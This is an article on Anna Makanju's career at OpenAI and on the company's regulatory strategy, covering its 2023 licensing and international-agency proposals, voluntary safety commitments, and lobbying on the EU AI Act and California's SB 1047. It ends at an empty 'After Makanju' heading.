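# Anna Makanju on OpenAI's regulatory strategy and international AI governance

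## Makanju's career and her work for OpenAI

Anna Makanju is an American lawyer and former national security official who led OpenAI's dealings with governments from 2021 until August 2024. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to regulate AI, toured six continents meeting officials and users, and argued for an international body to oversee the most powerful systems. Makanju ran the government side of that campaign. In January 2024 she defended a change in the company's rules on military use.

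It is hard to measure how much of the campaign was Makanju's work. Altman did most of the public talking, OpenAI published much of the rest under its own name, and Makanju's recorded statements are few and short. Altman's Senate testimony is therefore treated here as his position, and the proposals on the company's blog as OpenAI's, even where she probably contributed to them.

OpenAI's stated goal is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit everyone. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models existing at the time. "Global affairs" is OpenAI's name for its work with governments, covering policy, lobbying and diplomacy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) still used the name for the company's policy staff in September 2026,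 after Makanju's time in charge had ended.

### Before OpenAI

Makanju earned her law degree at Stanford in 2004. Stanford Law School's alumni profile *Anna Makanju* traces her interest in international law to coursework on genocide and the hope, common at the time, that courts could hold even national leaders to account. She clerked at the International Criminal Court and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, both in The Hague, and then at a US appeals court, before joining the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. She also spent five months as an organizer on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. After he won, she went to work at the Pentagon.

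At the Pentagon, Makanju worked on the defense secretary's policy staff, where she began with the countries of the former Yugoslavia and rose to chief of staff for European and NATO policy. She was then director for Russia at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. Next she worked at the US mission to the United Nations, where Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju* gives her title as senior policy advisor to the permanent representative, the American ambassador there. Her last government post was special policy advisor for Europe and Eurasia to Vice President Joe Biden, for whom she worked on the Cyprus peace process and the war in Ukraine. Aspen Security Forum's *Anna Makanju* gives her total time in these jobs as eight years.

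When the administration changed in 2017, she moved into technology. She first worked at SpaceX on widening international access to Starlink, its satellite internet service. In 2018 she went to Facebook, where she worked on policies for election interference and content regulation. The Facebook job seems to have prepared her more directly for OpenAI, since voter manipulation was one of the first things politicians asked about after seeing ChatGPT.

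Makanju joined OpenAI in 2021 as head of public policy, more than a year before the company released ChatGPT. By 2023 she was vice president of global affairs. The Obama Foundation's speaker biography from that year, *Anna Makanju*, describes her as leading the company's "policy and engagement strategy".

### Briefing officials first

In early 2023, OpenAI's approach in Washington was to explain its technology before asking for anything. Altman went there in January, two months after ChatGPT's release. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023), he spent the meetings correcting misconceptions about the chatbot and explaining what it could and could not do. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, an article for the AI news outlet Transformer, Lapowsky calls the wider effort an "educational road show and charm offensive" and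 says Makanju was largely responsible for leading it.

The lesson lowered lawmakers' expectations of the current product but raised their expectations of what was coming. In the same January meetings, Semafor reported, Altman told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to AGI. This second message mattered more for policy, because a lawmaker who thinks ChatGPT is roughly as far as the technology will go has little reason to create a regulator for much stronger models.

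Makanju's recorded views are closer to the second half. In Stanford Law School's profile of her, she complained of a "narrative" that AI was less capable than the laboratories claimed, and said she believed it would transform everyone's life within a decade, probably sooner. She discussed the briefings again in an October 2025 podcast interview. The chapter list published with it in *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think* (Bovell, 2025) has entries on how world leaders reacted to demonstrations, the gap between private and public conversation about AGI, and the trouble with policymakers who do not use AI.

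Whether this counts as education or lobbying depends partly on one's opinion of Makanju, and accounts of her are mostly favorable. A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that she was "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety. A former Obama administration official was more reserved, saying she was trying to get OpenAI an audience and have people see it as a constructive player. Both spoke anonymously. Their accounts are largely compatible, because even a sincere briefing wins access for the company that gives it, and that company chooses which examples the officials see.

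### Congress in May 2023

The Washington work peaked in the first half of May. CNN (2023) reported that Altman and several other technology executives met Vice President Kamala Harris and, briefly, President Biden at the White House. House leaders had also invited him to the Capitol. Goba (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*, described the visit as part of a series of lessons for members that already included a trip to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and quoted the Republican speaker, Kevin McCarthy, as wanting to "educate everybody" on the subject. So both Congress and OpenAI wanted these briefings.

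On the evening of May 15 Altman had dinner with more than 60 House members, about evenly split between the parties, and showed them various uses of ChatGPT. Someone in the room told CNN that the lawmakers were "riveted" and that most of them accepted that regulation would be necessary. Altman stressed that AI was a tool and not a creature. Ro Khanna, the Democrat whose California district includes Silicon Valley, thought Altman's most useful contribution was "ramping down the hype".

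The next morning at ten, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Makanju sat behind him. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists nine senators from the subcommittee and four others, a large turnout for a subcommittee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of claims made for AI. Marcus had joined the call for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

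Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a short speech in what seemed to be his voice. He then told the room that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the sound and that ChatGPT had written the words. He said he worried that the same tools could have produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender. He also said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had a second chance. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

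Altman had a friendly audience. Before Altman testified, Blumenthal thanked him from the chair for being "very constructive" about the dangers as well as the promise. Altman then made OpenAI's most important request of the year, for a licensing system under which developers of the most capable models would need a government's permission. Lawmakers called his willingness to accept regulation "refreshing", according to Lapowsky. Four senators later sent him written questions, and the Senate Judiciary Committee printed his replies with the transcript. A policy team normally drafts such replies, though these carry only Altman's name.

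The goodwill in the room is only weak evidence that the briefings worked, because senators had their own reasons, chiefly concerns about social media, to welcome an executive who asked for rules.

### The world tour

Altman announced a world tour in a tweet on March 29, according to WeeTracker's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AI Revolution On Nigeria Tour* (2023). The plan in April was for 17 cities, as reported in ETCentric's *OpenAI’s Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour*. *Insights from global conversations* (2023), OpenAI's own report of June 29, lists a larger tour of 25 cities in 22 countries over four weeks in May and June, with meetings with "dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state".

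Semafor lists the tour's first four stops as Toronto, Washington, Rio de Janeiro and Lagos, all within a week, which would make the dinner and the Senate hearing part of the tour. But an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) on the day of the hearing described the trip as something Altman was still planning. In Lagos, the only scheduled stop in Africa, he met entrepreneurs, students and government representatives. He also appeared in Lisbon at the Bilderberg meeting, a private gathering of political and business leaders, according to Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI*.

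By May 24 he was in London, where he spoke at University College London and then left to meet the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Admirers mobbed him after the talk, and the reporter for Fortune (2023) thought the trip felt like a victory lap. Elsewhere in Europe he met Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Within one week in early June, according to Quartz, he visited Israel, Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and met the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol. In New Delhi on June 7, he told an audience that a nationally funded AI effort "feels like a good idea" for a country like India (Phartiyal, 2023). On June 13 he spoke to at least 1,000 people in Singapore.

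According to Singapore Management University's account, Altman said he wanted to get out of the Silicon Valley bubble and understand how AI looked from other places. Quartz read the trip as a sign that he was determined to shape the debate on regulation. The guest list supports both readings, since he met with Macron but also spent an hour with high school students in Lagos.

OpenAI reported afterwards that the leaders' views had been remarkably consistent. They wanted their citizens to benefit from AI, with guardrails, and they wanted continuing dialogue with the leading laboratories and safety commitments from them. They were also open to exploring a global framework for powerful future models. Altman had said in Tel Aviv that he was encouraged by how much leaders wanted to contain the dangers, according to the Irish Examiner's *OpenAI boss ‘heartened’ by desire of world leaders to contain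 risks*. OpenAI was summarizing private conversations, and its account suited a company that had just proposed international oversight, so it should probably count for less than what those governments later did.

Lapowsky credits Makanju with leading the road show for policymakers as a whole but does not tie her to particular meetings. OpenAI wrote that the team on the tour was "led by our CEO" and did not mention her. The work fits the job she held, and her years on European and UN business would have been useful.

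Fast Company profiled Makanju on September 11, 2023. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where she was a nonresident fellow, published a notice about the profile under her own byline. The notice, *Makanju featured in Fast Company on generative AI technology* (2023), summarizes the profile as an account of how she promoted generative AI and its possible uses in public policy while working with government institutions on the risks. The same month, TIME put her on its first TIME100 AI list, where her title is given as vice president of global affairs (People of Color in Tech, 2023).

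### Replacement by Chris Lehane

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Chris Lehane, a consultant and veteran Democratic operative, was one of the people who helped him through the crisis. Lehane had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, fought local housing rules on behalf of Airbnb, and helped set up Fairshake, a political fund that spent heavily against politicians hostile to cryptocurrency. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 as vice president of public works. By August he had replaced Makanju as vice president of global policy, and he later became chief global affairs officer.

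The only account of why Makanju left the job comes from a former OpenAI employee, who told Lapowsky that the company had moved her involuntarily to a role the employee described as less prominent. The employee asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, and OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. The claim is plausible, given that another executive took over Makanju's main responsibility, but nobody else in the Transformer article backs it up, though Lapowsky interviewed 18 people for it. Lapowsky, who also wrote the 2023 Fast Company profile of Makanju, discloses that Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which funds a group that has fought OpenAI over AI safety bills and its corporate restructuring.

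Her new title was vice president of global impact, but some later sources used the old one. Bovell introduced her as vice president of global affairs in October 2025. Lehane had taken over more than a year earlier, so Makanju was not running OpenAI's government relations when she gave that interview. The alumni profile from the summer of 2025 uses the newer title. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), a note by the chair of the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm, does too.

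In a note dated March 24, 2026, Taylor announced that Makanju would join the foundation in mid-April as head of AI for civil society and philanthropy. Makanju explains in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that the program is meant to help non-profits, aid organizations and other charitable institutions use AI. The program's first grant is $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, an American health network, which will start by trying to double hepatitis C cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

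## The case for licensing and international oversight

Makanju's own part in this case is small. In July 2023, two company announcements included short statements from her, both concerning promises AI companies made about their own conduct. On July 21, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, with no legal penalty for breaking them. In OpenAI's announcement, Makanju said that policymakers were considering new laws for highly capable AI and that the commitments would "contribute specific and concrete practices to that ongoing discussion". Five days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, she said that achieving AI's benefits "requires oversight and governance", but did not say who should provide the oversight.

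In the second statement, Makanju said it was vital that AI companies, "especially those working on the most powerful models", find common ground and advance their safety practices. Two months earlier, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, had begun a sentence with the same words, but he went on to say that companies must meet safety requirements and that the government should consider licensing to make sure they did. The same people may well have drafted both. Makanju's version omits licensing, perhaps only because three other companies had to agree to the announcement.

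She had a better opportunity to make this case a year later, at a July 2024 panel published as Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024). The moderator asked whether the speakers liked a Republican plan to let companies lead on AI without much regulation. Makanju answered that everyone was struggling to balance innovation against public trust, and that the United States was behind on regulation and ought to take the lead. She also joked that OpenAI was probably the most heavily regulated company per capita on Earth. She did not bring up licensing or a global agency. Obama Foundation's *Democracy Forum 2023* (2023) places her on an AI panel but does not quote her. The chapter list for her October 2025 interview with Bovell has an entry on whether the world can cooperate on AI but none on licensing.

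Makanju does not appear to have endorsed either proposal in her own name. She led the office that promoted them, and OpenAI thanked her and five others at the end of its main essay on international oversight. But the arguments below are Altman's or the company's.

### How licensing would work

Altman gave the clearest version of the licensing idea at the Senate hearing in May 2023, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. According to the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He then proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He also wanted audits by experts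 from outside both the company and the agency.

OpenAI proposed further mechanisms on June 12 in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked how to hold AI developers accountable. The comment suggested that developers might have to register training runs that they expect to produce highly capable models, and that they would need a license to create a model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". License holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. OpenAI also suggested licensing requirements for companies that supply computing power. A cloud provider might, for instance, have to see a license before renting out enough chips for a very large run, though OpenAI did not specify this.

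OpenAI was more cautious about audits than its chief executive had been. Altman told Kennedy he would require them, while OpenAI told NTIA that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" and that it was still unclear how to pick the assessors or what standards they should apply.

OpenAI compared its proposal to licensing in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. At the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, while Josh Hawley suggested letting people who are harmed sue the developers. Both ideas work reasonably well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less well for a model that could help someone make a new pathogen. A lawsuit would come after people had been harmed, and someone planning to cause an outbreak would ignore a rule about permitted uses. Requiring permission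 in advance avoids both problems. This is the best argument for licensing, although Altman did not put it quite this way. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do in 2023.

Suppose a large company plans the biggest training run so far. It registers the run and applies for a license, and the agency checks its security before the cloud provider turns on the chips. When training ends, the company tests whether the model can copy itself or give useful help with a biological weapon. If the model does give such help, the company has to fix the problem, and outside auditors have to confirm the fix, before the model goes on sale. If the company later drops its safeguards, the agency can revoke the license.

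A startup that trains a small model to read hospital invoices, for example, would need no license or audit because its model is far below the threshold. Health and privacy laws would still apply to it. Altman told the senators that small developers would still have to "comply with things", but he did not say which.

### What the companies promised instead

The voluntary commitments were a stopgap. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. There were eight:

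- test models, with outside experts, for dangers such as weapons development, hacking and self-replication
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run a copy of a model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what models can and cannot do
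- research harms to society, such as bias
- build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer

The first of these overlaps a good deal with the tests Altman wanted. The last is hardly a restriction. The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so OpenAI did not have to apply them to GPT-4.

The commitments differ from licensing mainly in that a company could run every test it had promised, find a serious problem and still release the model, whereas a licensing agency could refuse permission. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not explained how test results would affect their decisions to release a model, or how they would decide whether to publish its weights.

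The Frontier Model Forum asked even less of its members. They had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to safety and contribute to the Forum's work. In its first year, the Forum would identify good practices, support research and share information. The four founding companies were to set up the charter, funding and executive board themselves. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the White House commitments but were not among the founders. The founders gave the Forum no power to inspect a member or hold back a model.

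One of its planned products, a public library of tests for frontier models, could still help a licensing agency, which would need such tests. But the companies would then be writing some of the tests their own models have to pass.

### Where to put the threshold

Licensing depends heavily on the threshold at which it applies, and OpenAI never settled on one. At the hearing, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easier option was a threshold based on compute, the amount of computing that goes into a model. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate.

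Ossoff pressed him for examples of such capabilities. Altman asked to follow up later, then named two: helping to create novel biological agents, and persuading or manipulating people. The second does not work well as a threshold. Earlier in the hearing, Gary Marcus had told the senators about a paper on how chatbots with opinions change their users' views. If existing chatbots could already persuade people, Altman's test would have covered the models he wanted to leave alone. He was improvising, and it would be unfair to hold him to the wording. But in his written replies of June 22, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) still listed "precisely how to define such models" among the open questions.

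Makanju made a similar concession at Aspen, saying that people did not yet know what catastrophic risk meant or how to measure it. She was "really bullish" on the AI Safety Institute, a US government body, because it could give regulation a scientific basis. An agency cannot fairly refuse a license over a risk nobody can measure, so her remark is a good reason to build the testing body first. It also suggests that OpenAI had asked for licensing before the tools for it existed.

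A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. A license to create a model therefore has to be based on a forecast of its capabilities. It is probably sensible to use both of Altman's options, with compute determining who must register and apply before training, and capability tests determining what they may release. The NTIA comment can be read this way, though OpenAI did not describe a two-stage system.

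Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* makes the standard free-market objection that compliance costs keep new companies out. It adds that Altman could easily recommend licensing because OpenAI was already established and had billions in support. OpenAI's answer was that licensing should apply only above a threshold. Altman told the senators that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that the law should leave room for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers.

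That answer works for the startup with the hospital invoices, but less well for a new company that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier, which would need the same license as OpenAI and have less money to get it. It also doesn't help an open-source project above the threshold. Once a developer has published a model's weights, revoking its license does not recover the copies other people have made.

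The answer also gets weaker over time. Altman acknowledged that a compute threshold would have to come down as developers found more efficient methods. Suppose the invoice startup discovers how to match the large company's model with a fiftieth of the compute. Keeping the threshold where it is would leave a dangerous model outside the rules, but lowering it would bring in the small developers that OpenAI promised to spare. The exemption is safe only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive, and OpenAI expected the cost of building advanced AI to fall every year.

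The United States has since tried something close to licensing without passing a law for it. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which officials may get up to 30 days with some advanced models before release. The White House does not plan to publish it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the program is a form of involuntary licensing, since the administration had already revoked public access to Fable, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Altman's 2023 proposal looks better here because it called for stated safety thresholds that outside experts could check, so a developer would at least know what it had to pass. By May 2025 he was less enthusiastic about strict rules and asked Congress for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

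### An IAEA for AI

A US license would not bind developers in other countries. OpenAI therefore proposed an international agency that could inspect the most powerful AI projects everywhere and set limits on them. It modeled the proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six days after the Senate hearing, sets out the plan. Altman wrote it with two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

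The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or resources. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether systems met safety standards. It could also limit how widely developers deployed a system and set the level of security they had to maintain. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of these requirements, and individual countries could then put them into law. The July commitments fit the voluntary step quite well.

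The proposal would limit the agency to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Models below the threshold would not need licenses or audits. The proposal also raised a more drastic idea, an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI could improve each year, which the new agency could help enforce.

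In Abu Dhabi in June, during his world tour, Altman warned of "existential risk" and again suggested the IAEA as a model, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO suggests global agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*.

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, doubted that the nuclear model was the right one for AI, though he accepted that the comparison looks reasonable at first sight. IAEA safeguards give other countries confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. An obvious difficulty is that inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear material, but a trained model is a file. Someone who steals the weights can copy them in any country, and the original will still be where the inspectors last saw it.

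AI and nuclear technology also differ in ownership. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, pointed out at the hearing that government had been involved in nuclear technology from the beginning, at least in the United States. Private companies built the leading AI models. An intergovernmental agency would have to inspect firms that knew far more about the technology than its staff. Richard Blumenthal raised the same worry about a US agency, saying that companies would "run circles around" it if it lacked enough scientific expertise.

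Governments in 1957 already knew that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. By contrast, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an article sympathetic to nuclear-style rules, calls the extinction argument for AI "hypothetical and unproven" because it relies on AGI soon emerging from language models. This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had a model, Astra, that it placed at its own "critical" level for hacking ability. That rating does not prove a risk of extinction, but it gives governments a reason to want inspections even if they doubt that risk.

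The best defense of the comparison is that inspectors could monitor the chips instead of the software. Altman made this argument to Durbin, while admitting that a global agency "sounds naive". Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, few suppliers make competitive ones, and the United States has power over those companies. Copying a finished model is easy, but training a new one takes large data centers, which are about as hard to hide as some nuclear facilities. This defense seems mostly right for the handful of giant training runs, but it fails for stolen weights and for any method that makes training cheap.

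The proposal also conflicts with OpenAI's argument, in the same essay, against trying to stop superintelligence. OpenAI said that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. An agency that inspects every project above a threshold would need much of the same surveillance to find them all, though it would need less cooperation than a ban because developers could continue legally.

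China is the hardest case. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, told Altman that no arrangement would work without it. Altman replied that the answer did not necessarily have to be a world organization, as long as some set of controls had global effect. In his fallback, the United States would set standards and use its hold on the chip supply to get other countries to follow them. That is more achievable than an IAEA for AI, but it would not be a body that countries join.

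### Access for other countries

In later interviews, Makanju talked more about who gets to use AI than about who may build it. In April 2024 she said that the US government needed to expand broadband so that more people could benefit, according to Semafor's *Why OpenAI's Makanju is bullish on government using her company's tech*. She said that AI might widen the existing gap, and that this was one of the things that kept her up at night.

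By October 2025, Makanju had the same worry about whole countries. Bovell's summary of their interview mentions "the urgent challenge of unequal AI access" and Makanju's view that AI could be immensely beneficial, but not by default. One chapter of the interview is about how to keep half the world from being left behind, and another is about why emerging economies are more optimistic about AI.

This fills a gap in the 2023 proposal. The IAEA inspects countries but also helps them use nuclear energy, which gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to accept the inspections. OpenAI's proposal included the inspections but not the help. A country with no frontier developer of its own would gain some safety from such an agency, but it might reasonably ask for access to the technology too. Wider access would bring OpenAI more customers, so Makanju's concern also served the company's business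 interests. Her concern for access had limits, at least in 2024. At Aspen, she credited the Biden administration with making it harder for America's adversaries to catch up.

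## Whether OpenAI's lobbying matched its public case

In June 2024, two months before Lehane took over her job, Makanju told the Financial Times that OpenAI did not approach governments thinking "we just need to get in there and quash regulations". She said this was because OpenAI did not have "a goal of maximizing profit" but did have a goal of making AGI benefit all of humanity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure* dates the report to June 13.

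Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. One version of the charge, the free-market objection to licensing, is that OpenAI wants rules so demanding that only it and a few rivals can meet them. Another is that OpenAI persuades officials to soften rules until they barely constrain it. These versions predict nearly opposite behavior, so a critic who holds both could count almost any lobbying as capture.

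It is more useful to compare OpenAI's public statements with what it asked for once officials had drafted a law. If Makanju was right, OpenAI should sometimes have backed binding rules it could have avoided, whereas the critics would expect it to have supported regulation in general but opposed most actual bills.

Her stated reason is weaker now than when she gave it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI in June 2024, but that December the company announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit. The business is now a public benefit corporation, which can pursue profit alongside a stated public purpose.

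### The EU AI Act

The best evidence from Makanju's tenure comes from Brussels. The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on systems that count as "high risk". *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on European Commission records that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, almost a year before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what good regulation would look like.

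OpenAI gave its answer that September in a seven-page paper. It argued that GPT-3, a precursor to ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The paper made several requests:

- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass as human work, and rely on a separate labeling rule
- let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first
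- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check

Some of these requests seem reasonable. A safety fix should not have to wait for paperwork, and software that drafts a job description is very different from software that chooses who gets the job. The request about human-like text probably mattered most to OpenAI, because producing such text is most of what a chatbot does.

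Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the paper for TIME and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected as soon as anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for the company's comments and that the Act had changed substantially since then.

OpenAI has a partial defense, because it wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and Altman's licensing proposal would also have exempted models like GPT-3. But in Brussels the company argued that the risk came mainly from how people used a model. IBM, rather than OpenAI, made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023.

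The timing of Altman's own comments is harder to explain. In London in May 2023, about a week after asking senators for a licensing agency, he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. The Act was still being negotiated, so the threat could pressure lawmakers to weaken it, even if Altman wanted regulation and objected only to this particular law.

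The version the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of requirements for powerful "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category. The amendment on human-like text was gone. Systems that merely assist human decisions were exempt, which Leufer thought "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". It is unclear how much of this was OpenAI's doing, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction.

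The final law was less favorable to OpenAI than the Parliament's text. Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation* reports that the final Act covered the company's most advanced models and gave regulators access to training data for high-risk systems in specific cases. OpenAI had opposed access to pre-training data, the vast datasets a model is first trained on, and argued that the data later used to tune a model for particular tasks reveals more about its risks. The company has since accepted at least part of the European approach. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its June 2026 policy agenda that it was the first US company to sign the Act's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models.

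### Staff and spending

OpenAI's global affairs team grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by June 2024, and the company planned to reach 50 by the end of that year. The staff worked in the United States, Belgium, Ireland, France, India, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom. David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, attributed the growth to earlier understaffing. He said ChatGPT had 100 million users while the company had three people for public policy, so when a senior official wanted to talk, sometimes "there was nobody who could pick up the phone". Computing reports a complaint from within the industry that OpenAI was replacing AI policy specialists with ordinary tech lobbyists. Its hires included Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator, and Chan Park, who came from Microsoft to lead policy in the US and Canada.

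Federal lobbying, which companies must report to Congress every quarter, rose later than the headcount:

| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | about $0.3 million |
| 2024 | about $1.8 million |
| 2025 | just under $3 million |
| First half of 2026 | $2.22 million |

The 2025 figure is from a tally by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* summarizes it and puts the increase over 2024 at roughly 70%. The first two rows are estimates based on that increase and on a total of $5.01 million for 2023 to 2025 from Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. The 2026 figure is from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

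OpenAI therefore spent most of this money after Makanju's time in charge. In the first quarter of 2024, while she was still in charge, it spent $340,000, compared with $3.1 million for Google and $7.6 million for Meta. Two years later, it spent $1 million in a quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). That was still well below Google's $2.9 million and Meta's $7.1 million, and below Anthropic's $1.6 million.

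Spending totals show how hard a company is lobbying but not which policies it supports. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 discloses $890,000 of spending on subjects such as artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and copyright, but does not state what its lobbyists wanted. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained in Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The article also notes that some of the companies favor more oversight.

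The federal totals also leave out state lobbying and campaign donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major funder of Leading the Future, a political fund that raised $125 million in 2025 and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Lapowsky reports that Lehane helped create the fund. OpenAI denies directing it and wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that no outside political group speaks for the company. That may well be true, but it would probably not reassure a state legislator considering a similar bill.

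### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature took up SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that called for extra safety checks on models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety and security protocols against critical harms, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and the state's attorney general would have helped enforce them. The bill was milder than licensing in one important way, since developers would not have needed permission to build a model. Its threshold was also the kind OpenAI said it wanted, far above what a small startup would spend to train a model.

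OpenAI opposed the bill. In an August 21 letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) said it supported the intent behind some provisions but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. Kwon mainly argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which federal agencies are better equipped to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small number of experts. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California.

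Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, though Kwon did object to state bodies enforcing the rules on weapons risks. He did not argue that the safety protocols were unreasonable or impossible to write.

The federal argument was consistent with Altman's request to the Senate for a national agency. It would have been more convincing if OpenAI had had a comparable federal bill to support. The letter endorsed three bills in Congress. Kwon said one backed the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third funded AI education. As he described them, none would have put a new safety duty on OpenAI.

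Two former OpenAI researchers criticized the company's position in a letter, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). In early September, a group of current staff signed an open letter supporting SB 1047, which Kwon had told employees they were free to do. A former employee told Lapowsky that longtime staff saw the bill as fairly light-touch and thought the policy team had "gone too far off leash". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

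Lehane took over the policy role from Makanju that same month, but OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before he officially had the role. That would place the decision during Makanju's tenure. Her own opinion of the bill is not on record.

### After Makanju

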